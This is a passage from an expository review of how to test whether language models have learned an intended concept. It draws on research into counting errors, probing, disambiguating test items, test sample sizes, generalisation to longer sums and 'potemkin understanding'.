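A model can also give a wrong total while its activations contain the right one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. With spaces between the words, Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

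Linear probes could read the count from the activations of all five models, including those that answered wrongly. Venkatesh checked which number each model would give if it had to answer at each layer, and traced the wrong answers to blocks of neurons about nine tenths of the way through the network. Switching off the block responsible changed the answer, so the block contributes to it. Putting commas between the apples corrected the answers of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the smallest Llama model still answered 8.

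Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, compared seven open models on the same 1,300 lists, each with 3 to 15 different items in brackets. If the models had a common weakness, such as trouble with words that consist of several tokens, they should have made similar mistakes. They didn't:

- Qwen2.5 32B tended to give even numbers. On lists of common words it was right every time for 10 items but only 5 per cent of the time for 11, when it tended to answer 12.
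- OLMo 2 32B concentrated its wrong answers on a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11.
- Llama 3.1 70B almost always answered too low when it was wrong.

Long words weren't the cause either. Lists of random strings contained about four times as many tokens as lists of common words, yet all seven models did better on the random strings.

Training Qwen to follow instructions seems to have widened the gap between its accuracy on even-length and odd-length lists. Before that training, the 32B model was 47 percentage points more accurate on common-word lists of 10, 12 or 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 or 15. Afterwards the gap was 77 points. The researchers could not find out which part of the training was responsible.

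When the models answered wrongly, a linear probe still gave the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for a probe with shuffled labels. This suggests that the error arises late, after the models represent the count but before they choose a number.

The same mistake may need different repairs in different models. Gemma 2 27B also tends to turn odd totals into even ones. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late block of neurons, which corrected 20 to 25 per cent of these errors in two Qwen models but only about 6 per cent in Gemma. Even in the 32B Qwen model, the change spoiled more answers (182) than it fixed (84).

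Making the models list the items before giving the total was simpler and worked much better. Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo all then got at least 97 per cent right. These lists contained different words, unlike a row of identical letters, so the model could match each written item to its place.

### How much a probe can show

A probe can find the right count even if the model hasn't counted. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of models that process images, warns that with simple artificial pictures a probe can exceed 99 per cent accuracy before the model processes the input. Rows of repeated words have a similar weakness, because a row with more words is also longer. Venkatesh's probes used only 13 such rows, so they could have detected the length of the prompt instead of the number of apples.

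Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the target letter with other letters, so that a long row might contain few targets. Probes could still tell count from length, and they came within one of the right count in 43 to 86 per cent of cases. But they were exactly right in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, and were exactly right more often than the models' own answers in only three of six models. So on these rows, the models mostly contained an estimate of the count that their answers did not reflect, rather than an exact count.

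In some cases the model could clearly have used the information. *RepProbe* (2026) tested models that watch a video and say how many times an action occurs, from 1 to 20. Its probe read the same activations that the model converts into an answer and was no more complex than the model's final step, but it was more accurate than the model. The probe had the advantage of being fitted for this task alone, on 1,000 labelled clips, while the model's final step has to serve for every word the model might produce. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, which used pictures of Go boards, likewise reports that image models represent quantities well beyond the range on which they learned to count.

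### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

A person counting 600 identical letters by eye, without pointing or writing anything down, might well get the wrong total too. We would still say they know how to count, because they can explain what they were trying to do and can get it right with a pencil. Linguists similarly distinguish between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker actually says on a particular occasion.

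Language models meet some of the same conditions. Dai and Fan report that the written reasoning nearly always includes the counting rule, even when the total is wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues' models could count short lists after writing them out. A model that can run code could also use a program to count the letters, provided the program gets the original row and not the model's faulty copy.

Writing out a tally or running a program is a different task from answering immediately, because the page or the computer stores the count and the model doesn't have to keep it in its activations. Success with these aids is good evidence that the model has learned what counting requires, but it doesn't show that the model uses a general method without them.

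A limit doesn't settle that question either. A mechanical counter with three number wheels has a finite set of states, from 000 to 999, and fails at 1,000. Yet it follows a rule, because each wheel works the same way at every step and a fourth wheel would take it to 9,999. A list of 999 memorized positions would fail at the same point, but extending it would mean learning each further position separately. Dai and Fan's comparison with fingers doesn't distinguish these cases, since a child who counts on ten fingers may know that there are more numbers.

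The experiments inside the models give some support to each possibility. When a model continues correctly from a transplanted count, it appears to apply the same step from different starting points, as the wheels do. Gemini's errors of exactly 100 also look like one wheel failing while the others keep turning. But a counter that follows a rule shouldn't lose three quarters of its range when section signs replace commas. Ait Hou and colleagues also fitted a probe to lists of 3 to 10 items and applied it to lists of 11 to 15. The probe never gave the right number, and its average prediction stayed at about 10. If each further item changed the activations in the same way, the predictions should have kept rising.

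A shortage of memory is a more natural explanation when another task interferes with counting, as happens in people. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to about 95 when counting was its only task, but only to about 63 when it also had to follow a chain of words. It still reached 88 when given a text of the same length with no task in it. In the May paper, Dai and Fan argued from a similar experiment that counting and complex problem-solving compete for one limited resource. The evidence for this is weak, because their later tests of several tasks on two models found a clear effect only for the chain of words.

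Neither a missing concept nor limited memory seems to explain Qwen2.5 32B's trouble with odd numbers. The model can list the items and count them correctly, and a probe usually finds the right total in its activations even when its answer is wrong, so it doesn't seem to lack the concept of eleven. A memory that can hold a count of 14 should also be able to hold a count of 11.

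## How to test whether a model has the intended concept

Qwen2.5 32B always correctly counts a list of ten common words but almost always miscounts a list of eleven. Someone who tested only lists of even length might well conclude that it can count, because people who can count twelve words can also count eleven. A good test therefore has to check for mistakes that its author would never make.

### Choosing the test items

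Suppose a user has labelled 15, 39 and 35 "yes" in a prompt and wants to know whether the model took the concept to be odd numbers. The first step is to list rival concepts that fit the same examples. An obvious one is "whole numbers from 15 to 39". Less obviously, all six digits in the examples are odd, so the concept could also be "every digit is odd" or "the first digit is odd". Since no example is labelled "no", even "all whole numbers" fits. The list should also include a concept that, like Kripke's quus, changes at some point beyond the examples.

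The second step is to find disambiguating items. Four numbers are enough for this list:

| Concept | 27 | 41 | 301 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Whole numbers from 15 to 39 | yes | no | no | no |
| Every digit is odd | no | no | no | no |
| The first digit is odd | no | no | yes | yes |
| All whole numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd below 100, even from there on | yes | yes | no | no |

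No two rows are the same, so if the model has adopted one of these six concepts, its four answers will show which. The user should still try several numbers of each kind and compare the concepts' h-accuracies, because a single error could make one concept look like another.

Rivals to more complicated rules are harder to think of, but researchers can generate some automatically. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) did this in *PotARCin* for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To make plausible wrong answers, the researchers collected people's mistakes, borrowed pairs from similar puzzles and deleted steps from programs that compute the right answer. Deleting the carrying step from an addition program would likewise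 produce Smith's operation, in which 19 + 19 is 28.

A test should also include changes that should not affect the label. Replacing "41" with "forty-one" should leave the label the same, whereas replacing "41" with "42" should change it. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence that a model has a concept should combine both kinds of change with new cases.

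One study tested models on the concept of breaking a rule. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guest with a well-behaved guide dog breaks the wording of the ban but not its purpose, and a guest with a squawking parrot does the reverse. The researchers wrote new cases that appeared online only after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, took both wording and purpose into account, as 115 people did. Both the models and the people gave the wording less weight in the new cases than in older, published ones. In further experiments, changes to the instructions and to the numbers on the answer scale did not remove the effects of wording and purpose.

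### Choosing the range and the number of items

Hand-picked items exclude only the rival concepts that someone thought of. Random items can reveal others, but only within the range they come from, so the third step is to choose that range. How the user draws from it also matters. If the user draws evenly from the whole numbers up to a million, about 90 per cent of the items will have six digits, and only about one in 10,000 will have fewer than three. To cover all lengths, it is better to pick a length at random, then a number of that length.

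The last step is to decide how many items to use. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a random item differs from the intended one. The probability that n random items reveal no error is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent and n is 299, this is 0.99^299, or 0.0495. So if the model gets 299 random items right, the user can rule out a disagreement rate of 1 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the rate were 1 per cent or more, at least 95 per cent of such tests would reveal an error, not that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 1 per cent.

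| Random items, all answered correctly | Disagreement rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 64% or more |
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A user who accepts one error needs 473 items to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the items are independent draws. Twenty rewordings of the same sum are not independent, so they provide little more evidence than one.

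Tests often have too few items to show whether a model has learned the intended rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ARC, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best large model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent. With only one test grid per puzzle, researchers would often have concluded that the model had learned the rule when it would have failed on other grids.

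Still, the model's successes weren't spread randomly across the grids. It solved 63 per cent of them, and if each grid had independently had that chance of being solved, the model would have solved all ten in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. It probably found a rule that works for each of some puzzles and only part of the rule for others.

Random test items can't reveal a difference outside the range they come from, however many there are. If a model adds numbers of up to 20 digits correctly but does something else with longer ones, it will pass a test of sums within that range, whether the test has 299 items or 299,000.

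### Sums longer than the training sums

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found failures of this kind in models they had fine-tuned on addition. They tested each model on numbers of the lengths used in fine-tuning, then on slightly longer ones. Each accuracy below comes from 2,000 sums and is averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
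|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The scores at the trained lengths don't show how sharply accuracy falls when the numbers are one or two digits longer. In the last row, the researchers gave the model information about which column each digit belongs to, but no procedure for carrying. This inductive bias helped a great deal, although accuracy still fell steadily.

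These results don't show which rule the models had learned instead of addition. As Barman and colleagues acknowledge, testing a model on longer numbers also tests whether it can represent them, so it might fail before it starts adding.

### Stating a formula and applying it

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues tried to separate solving a problem from knowing the rule behind it. They used 214 pairs of word problems, with the same structure within each pair but different stories and numbers. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each. Both answers come from the formula (a − b − c) × d, which gives $3,485 for the laboratory.

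The test had three parts. The model solved the laboratory problem directly. Separately, it wrote a formula for Janet's problem and listed the quantity each letter stood for. Then, in a new prompt, it received its own formula and had to apply it to the laboratory's numbers.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B differed by only 1.4 points when they solved the second problems directly (91.6 and 90.2 per cent), but by about 15 points when they had to use their own formulas (86.9 and 72.0 per cent).

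The researchers then made the quantities much larger, up to 13 digits, and left the formulas unchanged. Accuracy fell to 43.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 30.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote more than 85 per cent of the formulas correctly. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition. It then solved 181 of those problems with the ordinary quantities but only 90 with the largest.

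### How much of this is faulty arithmetic

A person who multiplies 13-digit numbers by hand will often get them wrong, even if they understand the formula. The researchers' control supports this explanation. When they gave Qwen3-32B the large quantities with their letters but no formula, it scored 45.3 per cent, about the same as with its formula. They also required exact answers, limited the length of the replies and switched off the models' reasoning. So the results for large quantities are weak evidence of whether the models understood the problems.

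Arithmetic errors don't explain the gap as easily when the quantities are ordinary, because the direct test and the formula test used the same numbers. Qwen3-8B solved many problems directly but got them wrong when it used its own formula. Some of those formulas were wrong, which lowers the score but doesn't show that the model has trouble applying a formula.

In a further test, Llama-3.1-8B had to combine up to five simple operations on numbers from 1 to 9. It got 99.6 per cent of single operations right, but only 27.5 per cent of whole problems when it had to answer immediately. When it had to give the result of every numbered step, it got 97.2 per cent right. The model could do the operations and follow the rule, so its main difficulty was probably keeping track of intermediate results that it hadn't written down.

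All ten models in these experiments are open, most are small, and none could use a calculator. Larger models that can reason at length or run code would probably do much better.

### Right sums from wrong steps

Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit procedure for addition and asked them to record every step. At each step the model adds the last digits and any carry, writes one digit of the answer to the left of those already there, and removes the last digits. For 95 + 17, the record should be:

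```
95 + 17    carry 0    answer so far: (nothing)
 9 +  1    carry 1    answer so far: 2
 0 +  0    carry 1    answer so far: 12
Answer: 112
```

Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step and its last line implied 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the answer implied by its last line.

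The model evidently had another way of adding, so this isn't evidence that it lacked the concept of addition. A pupil who ignores an unfamiliar method and adds in the usual way may still understand addition. But if someone needs the model to follow a particular procedure, such as an audit rule, correct answers don't show that it did. The written steps don't reliably show how the model got its answer either.

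Models also gave right answers without sound derivations when they had to apply a stated test in geometry, such as whether three points lie on a line. OLMo 2 32B gave the right yes-or-no answer in 57 per cent of cases, while guessing would get about half right. Only 18 per cent of its responses had both the right answer and a sound derivation.

### Why short exams work for people

Exams have far fewer than 299 questions, yet teachers learn a good deal from them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, out of the countless ways possible. For instance, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to expose the usual misunderstandings.

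A keystone is a minimal set of questions that distinguishes the correct interpretation of a concept from every incorrect one that people actually have. Each incorrect interpretation gives a wrong answer to at least one of the questions. For example, one sum that needs carrying is enough to identify a pupil who forgets to carry. Examiners don't add a question to rule out quus, because no pupil has ever interpreted addition that way.

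If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built. Qwen2.5's trouble with lists of odd length is the sort of failure they mean.

To look for such failures, they treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got about 40 per cent of the questions wrong when they had to produce an example under certain constraints, and about 40 per cent when they had to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28 per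 cent of the time. (The paper gives this last rate as 0.55, because it doubles the figure so that guessing scores 1.)

A model that fails in this way might have a consistent but mistaken concept, or no consistent concept at all. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate prompt to say which of the two it had produced. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini's in fewer than 2 per cent. If a model labels its own example differently on different occasions, no single rival concept will fit all its answers.

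*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the same questions to people. Both criticisms seem right, and asking only for a definition is a weak test of anyone's understanding. When Mancoridis and colleagues added classification questions to that test, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. The post also says that doubling the failure rates makes the results look worse. It then halves all three rates, although the paper doubled only the classification rate. Even with these lower figures, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often.

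The argument about exams depends only on models sometimes making mistakes that people don't, not on the exact rates. The counting experiments are good evidence that models make such mistakes.

### Newer models and more uses of a rule

The models in the potemkin study are old, but a similar gap appears in newer ones. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on 400 ARC puzzles. Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, each model had to use the same rule in five other ways:

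- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work back from a second grid to a possible first one

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual way. But the five models passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent.

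Some of this drop comes from requiring five successes at once. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 puzzles were common to both runs. Most models used low reasoning settings, and the study didn't measure how often people would pass all five tests. Models often contradicted their own program even when it was correct, which is a clearer sign of a real gap.

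*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what characters in a story know or believe with how well they use this to answer further questions. The gap between the two depends heavily on the task. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4 per cent on recognition and 27.5 per cent on use. On another set, the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at use than at recognition.

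### Asking for the rule behind the answers

A model's description of a rule can also agree with its answers when both are wrong. In their experiment with invented words such as "wudsy", Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state the rule each time it labelled new shapes. For the 34 meanings that need only "and", "or" and "not", its labels matched its stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, but by the end it had stated a correct rule for only 15 of them. It never stated a correct rule for the 78 harder meanings, which depend on the other shapes in the set.

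GPT-4 still labelled about 93 per cent of the later shapes correctly for the simpler meanings, because a wrong rule can give the right label for most shapes. In one case, a shape was wudsy if it was blue or wasn't a circle, and GPT-4 gave the rule "rectangle or triangle". That rule mislabelled only blue circles, so it was right for 93 per cent of the examples.

GPT-4 stated its rule and then labelled the shapes in the same reply, so the words it had just written could have guided the labels. That would make the close match between rule and labels less impressive. The potemkin study put the definition and the later questions in separate prompts, which is a better way to test whether a model uses the concept it can describe.

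A model may state a rule that matches the intended concept only for the cases in the test. When the intended concept was "not a circle", GPT-4 said "triangle or rectangle", which counted as correct because the experiment had only circles, triangles and rectangles. A hexagon would distinguish the two rules because it fits only the first.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group behind *PotARCin*, looked at the rules behind right answers. The researchers gave models 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles that each illustrate a concept such as "above and below", and asked for both the answer and the rule. People then judged whether the rule was the intended one, another rule that fits the examples, or one that doesn't fit.

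OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 per cent of the tasks, and people solved 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest colours, sorting them by their code numbers and returning the second. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer.

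The comparison with people isn't quite fair. People saw coloured pictures, while the models got grids of numbers, which make rules about the order of numbers more likely. About 19 per cent of people's rules were also too unclear to classify. Still, a user who wanted the concept "middle" could not have relied on Claude's rule for the next grid.

When the models got the tasks as pictures, they scored lower on their answers than on their rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the tasks but solved only 29 per cent. It often misread the size of the grid, so it could find the intended rule and still give the wrong answer.

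A tester can find out whether a model failed to infer a rule or failed to apply it by stating the rule in words, without examples. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models only descriptions of invented languages with unusual rules. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. If a model applies a stated rule well but fails when it has only examples, the examples probably didn't convey the rule. If it fails both times, better examples are unlikely to help.

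### What probes and patching add

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the concept in them. A linear probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Barman and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra information about the structure of numbers. A probe could then read the last digit of the sum from its activations 85 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But this version got only 27 per cent of sums right when they were one or two digits longer than those in training.

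The probe used numbers below 1,000, so it couldn't show whether the information was still present in the sums of 16 or more digits that the model got wrong. A probe can also score low on information that the model has. The ordinary version got 94 per cent of sums right at its trained lengths, so it must have worked out the last digit somewhere, even though the probe barely detected it.

Similar activations for different tasks are also only indirect evidence that a model has a concept. Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's activations for pairs of puzzles. In a middle layer, two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar activations than two with different operations in 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance is 50 per cent. For puzzles with the same concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5 per cent. The grouping by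 operation remained when the researchers compared only grids that looked alike. But the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this grouping to solve the puzzles.

Activation patching changes a model's internal activations, so it is stronger evidence about how the model gets its answers than correct answers alone. For instance, the experiments with transplanted counts suggested something about how models count that correct totals could hardly have shown.

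Like a test score, a patching result covers only the inputs that researchers tried. The transplanted activations may also be unlike any the model normally produces, and without an intervention, other parts of the network may do the job that those activations did in the experiment.

### What each test can support

The tests below are ordered roughly from the weakest sense of "fixing a concept" to the strongest. The first tests support only the claim that the model labels the examples correctly, while the last bear on whether it has a rule that would extend to any case.

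| Test | What a good result supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the examples | The model labels the examples correctly | Any rival that fits them |
| Ask for the rule | The model can describe the concept | It doesn't use the concept it describes |
| Probe the activations | The relevant information is present | The model doesn't use the information |
| Disambiguating items | The model prefers the intended concept to the listed rivals | A rival that nobody listed |
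| Random items from the range | The model is right almost everywhere in the range | Rare exceptions, and any difference outside the range |
| Longer or larger cases | The model's method works at least this far | A change further on |
| Patching on short and long cases | The model uses the same steps for both | Different steps for cases nobody patched |

Disambiguating items and random items work best together, because disambiguating items catch rare but predictable mistakes and random items catch common ones that nobody predicted. A user who wants labels for the numbers up to 100 needs neither, since it is easy to check all hundred. For larger ranges, using both usually gives the best evidence that the model labels the cases correctly.

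Evidence that the model has a general rule requires the last two rows. Failure on longer cases counts against such a rule only if faulty arithmetic or losing track of place can't explain it, so the tester should let the model write out its steps and should check the parts separately. Success is more convincing if patching shows that the model uses the same mechanism on short and long cases. For instance, researchers could test whether Llama-3-8B relies on the same three heads to add 300 as to add numbers up to 30. Unlike a list of correct answers, a mechanism that treats every digit the same way gives a reason to expect that success on 500 digits will extend to 501.
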